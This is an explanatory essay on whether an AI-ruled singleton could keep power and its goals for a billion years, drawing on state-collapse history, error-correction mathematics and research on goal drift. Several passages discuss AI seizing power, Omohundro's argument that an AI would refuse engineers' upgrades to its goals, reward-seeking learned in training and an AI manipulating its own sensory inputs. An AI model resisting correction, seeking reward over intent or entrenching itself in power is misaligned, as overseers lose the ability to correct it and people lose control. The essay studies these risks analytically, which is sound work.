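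Experience doesn't seem to have helped China's emperors stay on the throne. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, regardless of how long the emperor had already ruled, and that half ended within ten years. But Scheffer and colleagues found that states themselves, including Chinese dynasties, became more vulnerable with age. Replacing emperors evidently did not prevent this, so making a ruler immortal might not prevent it either.

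An AI ruler would not die of old age, but it could still face a form of succession. If the regime replaced it with a more capable system, the new system's goals might differ from the old one's, as Khrushchev's differed from Stalin's.

### New technology that favours new values

The printing press played a significant part in spreading Protestantism, which ended the Catholic Church's near-monopoly in western Europe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish changes like this, where a technology helps new ideas spread, from changes where it gives an advantage to people who already hold certain values. Farming, for instance, brought larger groups of people together, which gave societies that accepted hierarchy an advantage over more egalitarian ones.

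They expect an AI regime to be much less vulnerable than past states and empires, for two reasons. First, a dominant regime would start so far ahead that a new invention would be unlikely to let a powerless group with different values overtake it, and once society reached technological maturity, there would be no major inventions left to make. Second, an AI's goals would restrict its methods less than people's values restrict theirs. A community that hated hierarchy would find it hard to run a large army, while an AI with egalitarian goals could use a hierarchy for as long as it was useful.

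Until then, the cause is weaker but still present. The argument about dominance is mainly about outsiders gaining power, but a new technology might instead change the goals of the regime's own AI systems. Stopping all research would prevent that, but could leave the regime stuck on Earth.

### Revolts and coups

In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers ordered to put down protests joined them instead, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would put this among the revolts that succeed because a regime's essential supporters rebel or stand aside. Loyal AI soldiers would remove that possibility. When the regime's supporters resist, a revolt can succeed only if the population is strong enough to beat an army, and people living under a singleton would probably never be that strong.

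Whether the AI systems would stay loyal is a separate problem. If they did not, one part of the singleton could turn on another, much as in a coup against a human dictator.

Repression has also made dictators vulnerable to their own mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which a dictator who represses opponents is safer for the moment but has more to lose later. The dictator then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. The paper cites disasters such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, where better-informed subordinates could not stop the leader. Kemp argues more broadly in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that autocracy and social complexity make a state look strong while hiding its weaknesses, according to Noema's *Humanity’s Endgame*.

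An AI regime could avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence if it knew how to build systems with both. But a singleton might use a less capable kind of AI whose goals were more stable. It would be choosing loyalty over competence for the same reason a dictator does, and it might make worse decisions as a result.

### Overextension

An empire that grows too large has to govern places where its orders arrive slowly and sending armies is expensive. Taagepera considers the Mongol and British empires examples of states that held vast areas only briefly. The Mongol Empire covered much of Eurasia by the middle of the 13th century. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the succession, and the empire broke into four parts that acted independently. The empire's size helped turn the succession dispute into a breakup, because each part was already large enough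 to survive without the others.

Ciliberti's data give only limited support to the idea that empires usually shrink before they fall. He used the number of modern countries inside an empire's borders as a rough measure of its size. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest extent, stayed there and then collapsed. Longer-lived empires did contract, mostly in the last fifth of their lives, but the average empire was about as big at its end as it had been over its life.

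An AI regime on Earth would almost eliminate distance as a cause of breakup. A radio signal can travel halfway round the planet in less than a tenth of a second, and every province could have administrators with the same training and goals. Messages between stars would take years, so the problem would return in a much more severe form.

### Elite conflict and fiscal strain

Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov's *Secular Cycles* (2009) attributes the decline of agrarian states to population growth. As the population grows, wages fall and rents rise, which at first enriches landowners. Landowners then multiply until there are too few estates and offices for them all, and they start fighting each other while the state runs short of money. In 15th-century England, nobles whose income from land had fallen since the Black Death fought for control of the crown in the Wars of the Roses. Resilience's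 *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) notes that Turchin's cycles last 100 to 300 years, which is consistent with the lifespans Kemp and his colleagues found.

An AI regime would remove most of this mechanism. It could make only as many administrators as it needed, and they need not want wealth or office for its own sake. Human inhabitants might still compete for status, but they would not command private armies.

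Fiscal strain is harder to remove. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit than the last. One of his main cases is the Roman Empire, whose emperors paid for a growing army and bureaucracy by raising taxes and putting less silver in the coins. By the end, the state had little left for emergencies.

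A singleton would not have to pay for wars with rivals, and it might be far richer than Rome. But it could still keep adding layers of monitoring, each to guard against a failure in the layer below. Tainter also argues that a failing state collapses fully only when it has no strong neighbour to absorb it. A singleton would have no neighbour to take over if its administration failed.

### Does a system without competitors rot?

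Robin Hanson combines several of these worries in *Will World Government Rot?*, where he suggests that some kinds of system decay with age while others keep improving. Individual organisms decay, but the biosphere keeps producing new forms of life. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while those with only a few innovate much less. Hanson worries that a world with a single system of government would be more like an ageing organism than a biosphere.

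Hanson's most detailed example is software. When programmers add features or adapt a program to new hardware, they tend to create links between parts that used to be separate. Each later change then takes more work because it affects more of the program. Tidying up the structure helps for a while, but programmers almost always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Hanson also cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly, and he takes the rise and fall of empires as a sign that they rot too. He added Scheffer and colleagues' results to the post after they came out.

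The evidence from firms is weaker than it looks. Hanson himself notes that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. *The mortality of companies*, by Hamilton, West and colleagues, examined more than 25,000 North American companies publicly traded between 1950 and 2009 and found a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that old firms were about as likely to die in a given year as young ones. Old firms may be sluggish, but a singleton with no competitors could survive being sluggish, provided it could still deal with emergencies.

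Software is a better analogy for an AI singleton, and decayed software is usually replaced. A singleton could write a new version of itself, test it in simulations or in one region, and switch over only when it worked. Human organisations can rarely do this. When a company's software becomes unusable, its managers can buy a replacement from someone else, but a singleton would have to recognise its own decay, approve its own replacement and make sure that the new version kept the same goals. If decay had already damaged its judgement, it might do none of these well.

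A singleton could also allow internal competition. Bostrom's definition permits many agents with conflicting goals, so rival firms, regional governments or teams of AI designers could compete under one authority. A bad method could then fail in one region while other regions carried on. But competition could renew the highest authority only if competitors could replace it, and then its rule would no longer be secure.

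Surviving a crisis raises the same difficulty for an old regime. Tim Lenton, who also co-wrote the study of ageing states, says that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. A singleton that cared only about staying in power could do the same, but one that wanted to keep its original goals for a billion years would have to change its methods and institutions without letting those goals change.

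Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, with few connections between their parts, but leaves the question open. A singleton that had stopped growing and inventing might stay that way, but one that kept expanding would have to keep modifying itself, and each change could add connections between its parts.

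## Can its records be kept free of errors for a billion years?

A singleton would need an accurate record of its original goals and of the programs its AI systems run, however much it reorganised itself. Formation Research argues that error correction could protect such data so well that a digital ruler could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". The mathematics comes close to supporting this if the claim is limited to the data and to a billion years, but it assumes that whatever damages one copy of the data leaves the others intact.

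### Copies and majority votes

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A bit error occurs when a bit flips to the other value, for instance because a cosmic ray struck a memory chip. The simplest protection is to keep three copies of every bit and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001 percent.

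Whole copies take up a lot of space, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that much less redundancy can be enough. His noisy-channel theorem applies to storage as well as to communication, since storing data amounts to sending it to the future. Every noisy channel has a capacity, *C*, which is the largest fraction of the stored bits that can be real data, with the rest serving as protection. If each bit flips with probability *p*, then

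C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the fraction is below *C*, some code can make the chance of error arbitrarily small for a long enough message. When 1 percent of bits flip, *C* is about 0.92, so roughly 9 percent extra storage is enough in principle. Keeping three copies takes 200 percent extra and still leaves some errors. The theorem doesn't directly show how to construct such codes, but according to Forethought the best modern ones come close to the limit.

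Shannon's proof assumes that the machines that encode and decode data make no mistakes. Over a billion years new errors would keep appearing, so a machine would have to repeatedly read the data, correct it and write it back, and that machine would make errors too.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann's lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (given in 1952, published in 1956) showed how to deal with such errors. He first considered a one-bit memory that has a probability *ε* of error at each step. After *s* steps, the probability that it holds the correct bit is about ½ + ½e^(−2εs), which falls toward ½, so in the long run reading the memory is no better than tossing a coin.

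Von Neumann's remedy was to run three identical machines and pass their answers to a component that outputs the majority answer. If each machine is wrong with probability *η* and the voting component fails with probability *ε*, the result is wrong with probability of about *ε* + 3*η*². For example, if the machines are wrong 1 percent of the time and the voter fails 0.1 percent of the time, the error rate drops to 0.13 percent. But even in the most favourable arrangement, voting helps only if *ε* is below one in six. Above that, repeated voting makes the answers worse until they are no better than chance. For arbitrary circuits, von Neumann's proof required *ε* to be below 0.73 percent.

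Tripling the machinery at every step quickly becomes impractical, since a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 3^160 components, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. So von Neumann proposed "multiplexing", which carries each signal on a bundle of many lines. The bundle means yes if at least 93 percent of its lines are on, and no if at most 7 percent are. After each operation, a restoring stage pushes the bundle back towards the closer of the two.

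By von Neumann's figures, if components fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 10,000 lines has a failure rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per operation, and a bundle of 20,000 has a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Doubling the bundle lets the machine perform over 500 million times as many operations at the same total risk. The redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. Extending a singleton's life from a million years to a billion would multiply its operations by a thousand, but by these figures it would add only about 3,400 lines to each bundle. Modern chips are far more reliable than the components von Neumann considered, so they would need much less redundancy.

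Von Neumann had to assume that the wiring between components never failed. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) removed that assumption. It proved that a simple row of identical cells, each prone to error and connected only to its neighbours, can compute reliably by constantly repairing its own organisation. The proof covers temporary faults, after which a cell works normally again, and Gács notes that permanent faults may matter more in practice.

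Gács also gives an upper limit. A memory made of *n* unreliable cells cannot hold even one bit for longer than a time that grows exponentially with *n*. This limit grows so fast that a modest memory could easily last a billion years. But no memory of fixed size could last "in perpetuity", however good its error correction. To last that long, a memory would have to keep growing, like Eubanks's archive, which gains a hard drive every year.

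### A petabyte for a billion years

In reply to a reader of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden calculated how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte intact for a billion years. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. He assumed an error rate, *p*, of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory. In his scheme, the system keeps multiple copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

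A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so an unprotected bit would flip about five times on average and the data would become noise. With three copies, the system loses a bit only if two copies flip on the same day. There are three ways to choose the two, so the expected number of failures is

3p² × (3.65 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 million.

That is about one bit in four billion. An AI model might work perfectly well with so few errors, but a single wrong bit in an encryption key can make a whole archive unreadable. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and there are ten ways to choose them:

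10p³ × (3.65 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.0001.

The petabyte would then have about a 99.99 percent chance of lasting a billion years without a single wrong bit.

An earthquake could still destroy all five copies if they were in the same building, so Finnveden puts a full five-copy set at each of five sites around the world. He supposes that each site has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any given day, or about once every three years, and that someone replaces it within a day. The data is lost only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has a probability of (0.001)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. The chance of getting through a billion years is

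exp(−10⁻¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 99.96%.

The whole scheme uses 25 petabytes to protect one. Finnveden thinks this would be a heavy burden if a civilisation did it for all its data, but a small one if it did it only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

Finnveden's error rate may be too low. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a study of memory in a large fleet of servers over two and a half years, found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours of operation, about 40 to 110 times his rate. If errors are independent, five copies at those rates would lead to between 6 and 130 failures over a billion years, but seven copies would bring the expected number below one millionth. Two more copies would therefore make up for even a hundredfold underestimate of the error rate.

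### When copies fail together

Errors in real hardware are not independent. At the lower of those measured rates, a one-gigabyte memory module would average about 1,800 errors a year. If errors struck at random, nearly every module would have had some, but only around 8 percent did. A small number of faulty modules must have produced most of the errors.

One defect can also corrupt up to 16 neighbouring bits at once, because adjacent blocks of a modern memory chip share a driver circuit (*Cerberus*, 2026). Storing five copies of a bit side by side would therefore be little better than storing one.

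Processors can be faulty too. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres sometimes gives wrong answers without any warning. Processors known to be faulty produced a wrong output about once every 51 days of testing, and the same chips kept failing. If one of them ran the daily majority vote, it could write the same wrong value into every copy. Finnveden's assumption that voting errors are negligible would be safe only if several different machines did the voting and compared results.

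*TrainSDC* (2026) found that the effects of some hardware errors fade as a language model's training continues, while others bias later updates and permanently damage the model. If a singleton archived a model damaged in this way, majority voting would preserve the damage, because every copy would contain it.

Careful engineering can deal with most of these problems by putting copies on separate chips and repeating calculations on different machines. The greater danger is a cause that affects every site. Suppose there is one such cause, with a probability of only one in a billion per year. Over a billion years, the chance that it destroys everything is

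1 − exp(−10⁻⁹ × 10⁹) ≈ 63%.

Building more sites would not reduce the risk of a single cause making every site fail. In Finnveden's example, the five sites together suffer about 1.8 billion failures over the whole period. If one failure in a billion had a cause that also made the other four sites fail, the data would have an 84 percent chance of being lost. For the data to have a 99 percent chance of surviving, the combined yearly probability of all such shared causes would have to be below one in 100 billion, which is too low for any singleton to confirm from experience.

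A design flaw could be a shared cause if every site used the same model of drive, and a bad software update could reach all the sites within hours. The repair process is especially worrying because it is designed to overwrite data at every site. If it ran once a day, it would run 365 billion times in a billion years. If each run had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing the same mistake everywhere, the chance of losing the data would be about 31 percent.

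A singleton could repair one site at a time and check the result before moving on. It could also use several unrelated designs of hardware and software, and keep some read-only copies of its records. Different designs help only if they have different flaws, though, and if the singleton's engineers were all copies of one AI, they might build the same mistake into every design.

It would also have to read its archives regularly, including the parts it rarely used. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives that found more than 400,000 cases where stored data no longer matched its checksum, a short code calculated from the original. The disk controllers missed about 30,000 of these, which the system found only by reading through the disks to check for damage. Errors could build up unnoticed in the same way in a record of the founders'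 goals that nobody had opened for a thousand years.

### Ageing hardware

Error correction can't recover data from a drive that has worn out. If a magnetic drive loses its magnetism, every copy on it is lost at once. Finnveden doesn't know how hard it would be to design a device that could last a billion years without maintenance, so he assumes that a working civilisation supplies power and copies the data onto new hardware before the old hardware fails.

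Keeping up this maintenance for a billion years would be hard. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) points out that paper survives neglect well, while bits need continual care and therefore continual funding. Finnveden's figures are very sensitive to delay. If the system corrected errors once a year instead of once a day, five copies would lead to about 13 failures instead of 0.0001. If replacing a lost site took ten days instead of one, the same method gives the five sites only about a 3 percent chance of lasting a billion years. If industry collapsed and nobody replaced anything for ten years, the chance that even one site was still working at the end of that time would be only about 12 percent.

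Sturdier sites would greatly improve these numbers, and Finnveden's failure rate is deliberately pessimistic. He also points out that a lasting order would need a functioning civilisation anyway, and that the computers running it could use the same error correction. That would protect the software, but the factories are physical machines, and other machines have to build their replacements. If hardware lasted five years, a billion years would require 200 million generations of it.

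### Machines that build machines

Errors could build up over those generations even if the blueprints stayed perfect. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) uses this idea to explain why nobody has found alien probes in the solar system. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that lands on an asteroid, mines it for materials and builds copies of itself, which fly on to other stars. In theory, such probes could spread across the galaxy in a few million years.

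Kowald compares self-replicating probes to living cells. Cells make proteins using structures called ribosomes, which are partly made of protein, so ribosomes help to build the next generation of ribosomes. If they are not accurate enough, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until the system breaks down, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical level of accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable value, and living cells normally operate above that level. In a probe, slightly inaccurate cutting, weighing or welding could cause the same decline.

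In Kowald's simple model, each generation of probes works 5 percent less well than the one before. Copying takes 500 years at first, slows as quality falls, and stops when quality drops below 10 percent. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion ends after 45 generations, 225 light years from home.

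The model is bound to end this way, because it includes a loss in every generation and no repair. Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe. He thinks they wouldn't bother, because extra precision would make copying slower and require more resources, and beings who live for a few thousand years at most would care mainly about results from nearby stars. An AI singleton that planned to last a billion years would have a much stronger reason to build in that accuracy.

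But precision alone would probably not be enough. If a factory system rebuilt itself every five years and lost one part in 100 million of its quality each time, it would be down to about 14 percent after a billion years. The system would need to correct errors in its machines as well as its data. Forethought argues that error correction could reduce copying errors to practically zero, which would also leave very little variation for evolution to act on. This is a good argument about blueprints, and perfect blueprints would help with the machines too. Each new part could be measured against the original design instead of the slightly worn part it replaced, and the measuring tools could be recalibrated against physical constants such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom.

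If inspection restored nine-tenths of the quality missing from each of Kowald's probes, quality would level off at about 99.4 percent and stay there indefinitely. The inspecting machines would have to remain good enough to do their job, a requirement similar to the threshold von Neumann found for voting components.

Nobody has built an industrial system that can reproduce itself completely. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), a metallurgist suspects the real obstacles are making every necessary material without supplies from Earth, and finding materials that don't deteriorate over 10,000 years or more of travel. Making the materials would be much less of a problem for a singleton on Earth, where a complete industrial base already exists, and deterioration matters less where machines can replace parts as they age. Both problems would matter more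 if the singleton had to settle elsewhere.

### Correct computation, wrong conclusions

Even perfect error correction only keeps stored data unchanged and makes computers carry out their programs exactly. If a program contains a mistake, every machine running it will repeat that mistake. An AI system could also reach a disastrous conclusion from misleading evidence without a single hardware error. Giving the same evidence to five identical copies would not help, because all five would reach the same conclusion.

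Forethought accepts that error correction doesn't protect against unexpected changes that come from processing data correctly, including changes to an AI's goals as it learns. The system would back up the new goals as carefully as the old ones. The archive might still hold an intact copy of the founders' goals, but that copy would matter only if the AI systems in charge still cared what was in it.

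## Would its goals survive learning and self-modification?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any AI with goals would resist changes to them, and Bostrom later called this "goal-content integrity". If he is right, an AI ruler would try hard to keep its original goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to enforce a constitution, and its engineers propose an upgrade that would make it care about economic growth instead. The AI can judge the upgrade only by its current goal, and it would enforce the constitution less well after the upgrade, so it has a reason to refuse.

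More formally, let *U* measure how well an outcome meets the AI's present goal, and *V* how well it meets some other goal. If two possible successors are equally capable, then

E[U | successor pursues U] ≥ E[U | successor pursues V].

Judged by its current goals, the AI never gains by switching to *V* and usually loses. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. For example, an agent might make itself vengeful so that rivals would believe its threats. A singleton has no rivals to deter, so it would rarely have this reason to change.

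The argument assumes that the AI has definite goals, can foresee how a change would affect them, and can make exactly the change it intends. If the last two assumptions fail, the AI still has a motive to keep its goals but may be unable to, just as someone may dread becoming callous in a hard job and become callous anyway.

An AI that had seized power might not have definite goals. Whatever goals it had would have come from training that went wrong, and they might be a jumble of habits that conflicted in new situations. In that case, the AI would have to decide what its goals were before it could protect them.

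### Goals that learning can change

If an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, storing that file with error correction would be nearly enough to preserve them. But people's values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, so learning something new can change what they care about. Forethought accepts that AI systems may turn out the same way, and Hanson writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that he expects them to.

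Some causes of goal drift in humans need not affect an AI. Hunger, ageing and social pressure all change what people want, probably because such changes helped our ancestors to reproduce. Designers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave out these causes, but the AI would still have to learn in order to govern a changing world.

The behaviour of today's language models depends on their instructions, any other text they have processed during a task, and billions of numbers adjusted during training. They have no separate file of goals. Researchers have measured drift in this behaviour both within a task and during training.

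Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none directly told it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of its budget that the model invested as instructed, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent would give a score of 0.2.

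Averaged over 20 runs, models with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Reminding the models that this was their only goal significantly reduced drift in all of them. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

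In another experiment, the agents first had to pursue profit so they could cut emissions later. The longer they pursued profit, the worse they were at returning to their original goal. A singleton could face a similar problem if it spent thousands of years gathering resources before using them for its founders' purpose.

These results bear only loosely on a mature singleton. The models date from 2024, their goals came from a few lines of instructions, and the models themselves never changed, so restarting them would have removed all the drift. The test was also very short, since an AI running at 100 tokens a second gets through 100,000 tokens in less than 17 minutes.

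Starting a fresh copy of an AI helps less if the new copy has to read what the old one wrote. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents drift under pressure from the material they are working with, and that an agent can inherit drift from the record of earlier work. Most of the models did extremely well on short tests, which would not have revealed the drift. A singleton's AI systems would inherit a vast record of laws, precedents and plans, and a mistake in that record could influence every copy that relied on it.

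### What spreads in training

Training changes the model itself, so a fresh start does not undo its effects. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses to each task, and training makes the responses that earn more reward more likely in future. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the results with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

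Here *z* is how strongly a response shows some trait, *w* is how much training reinforces that response, and a bar marks an average. The first term covers selection. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it tend to receive more reward, even if the trait didn't cause the reward. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one version of the model to the next.

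The study trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. It allowed changes only in later layers of the network, which kept the second term at zero. The reward depended only on whether the answers were right, but the features still changed, and the equation accurately described how. An AI's goals could in principle shift in the same way, as a side effect of training it to do something else.

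How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the push a behaviour gets from each batch of training is proportional to its frequency times its average reward advantage. A behaviour in 1 percent of responses therefore gets the same initial push as one in 10 percent with a tenth of the advantage. The report, which covers 318 training runs, found that frequency and advantage together predicted changes better than frequency alone.

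Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to seek reward itself, by working out what the grader will reward and supplying it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at first.

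The direct evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions that had been through more reinforcement learning were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

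A singleton that kept training its rulers on new problems would face these pressures for as long as the training continued, and the pressures could favour whatever scored well over what the founders intended. The singleton could avoid them by freezing its rulers and letting them learn only from notes. The rulers could then drift only through what they read, but they might learn less well.

### When the world-model changes

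An AI can also become unable to apply its goal when its understanding of the world improves. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an AI that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it must work out what temperature means in that model before it can pursue its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", the set of things an agent's model of the world contains.

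He suggests translating the goal by matching each state in the new model to states in the old one. In his example, an AI believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

De Blanc's program looks for the translation that lets each model best predict what the other would predict, both about the effects of moving and about what the AI would see. After ten runs from random starting points, its best match was:

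| Position in the new model | Matching position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end of the old corridor matches the right-hand end of the new one, so the AI still knows where to stand. A goal of standing in the second position would have carried over less clearly, because the new second position would satisfy it fully and the new middle position would count as half a success. The AI could simply stand in the second position, but if something blocked that position, its behaviour would depend on a choice that its designers never made.

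De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a fixed list of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. An AI could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. But it would then have a reason to manipulate those inputs instead of changing the world, which is what its designers care about.

A singleton that served people might face such a crisis over the word "person". Its founders might have had only biological humans in mind, but later generations might include software copies, merged minds and beings that are conscious for a few seconds at a time. Several definitions of the word could fit everything the founders said, and some would leave most of the population without rights.

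### Trusting a successor

An AI might also change its goals by accident when it builds a better version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that a problem in logic arises with what seems the safest approach, demanding a proof that the new version will behave well. They call agents "tiling" if they build successors much like themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

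Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove the action safe within a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

1. The AI cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance. If it could predict them all, it would hardly need a successor.
2. It does know that the successor will act only when *T* contains a proof that the action is safe.
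3. To trust the successor, it therefore needs a general principle: if *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. It has to prove this principle within *T*, because it accepts no other kind of proof.
5. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves X, then X is true", then *T* can already prove X.

So the AI could apply the principle only to actions it could already prove safe without it. If *T* proved the principle for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when an AI is deciding whether to trust its own future reasoning. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that the difficulty applies to agents that reason by strict deduction and share the same axioms.

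The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker system, since *T* can prove some weaker systems reliable. But that successor could trust only a successor with a still weaker system. If the founders began with 100 levels of strength, the line would end after about 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the problem only partly solved.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and studies an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

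Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks an agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand to pay, even though its goal of making money stays the same. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that was best before the toss, would already pay, so it has no reason to change.

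Demski and his co-authors first prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. But this agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, which no real agent could do.

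Demski and colleagues' main theorem covers a more realistic agent, which knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This version needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

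They call the results sketches and expect even improved versions to be unrealistic at first. The theorems also take the agent's goal as given, so they don't help if its concepts change. They show only that an agent has no positive reason to modify itself. A singleton could make do with good evidence instead of proof, as human engineers do, but small doubts would add up over many upgrades.

### Asking the original judge

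Forethought proposes to manage all these risks by giving the most power to the systems that have changed least. When an institution faced a new kind of question, it would start up an unchanged copy of the mind its founders had stored, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The copy would learn only as much about the intervening centuries as the case required. Other AI systems would only have to follow these rulings and ask when they were unsure, rather than interpret the founders' goals themselves.

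After a hundred million years, the judge might need a long education to understand the question, and that education could change its values. Whoever briefed it could also steer its answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose waking many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them advise on how to brief further copies. Ten arguments can be presented in about 3.6 million orders, so the institution could try only a sample, but that might still reveal rulings that depended on the order.

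They list three signs that a well-informed judge has drifted:

- Its conclusions plainly contradict what the original clearly stated.
- A less-informed copy, on hearing a fair summary of its reasoning, says it has broken a rule that should never be broken.
- Its rulings depend on things that it agrees should not matter, such as the order of the evidence.

A majority vote among the copies would remove errors that were effectively random. If the judges could not agree, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best.

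A singleton could regularly reset the AI systems that do its daily work to a known state, and have other systems supervise those that need long experience. For example, an engineering system could start each project as a trusted AI with only the changes needed to give it the right skills. If AI systems can suffer, constant resetting might be cruel, which would matter more to a singleton that cared about its inhabitants.

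Resets stop drift from building up inside one mind, but each new session still carries some risk. At the speed assumed earlier, a judge that ran continuously and reset every 100,000 tokens would go through about 32 billion sessions in a million years. If each session had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a ruling that permanently changed the institution's goals, the chance of such a ruling would be about 3 percent over that period, and it would be almost certain over a billion years. Requiring several independent panels to confirm any change could make the risk per session much lower, as long as the panels did not all make the same mistake.

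Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

### An argument that fools every copy

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that such precautions would be enough. In a discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, he describes a civilisation that has permanently adopted hedonistic utilitarianism and so aims to produce as much pleasure as possible. It fills its territory with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure efficiently. One of its AI systems then discovers a convincing argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilisation, and the new design maximises something other than pleasure.

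In this case, every archive would be intact and every AI would sincerely believe it was serving the original goal. Restarting the original judge would not help if it had the same flaw, even if many copies of it voted. Changing the order of the evidence would not help either if the argument was persuasive in every order.

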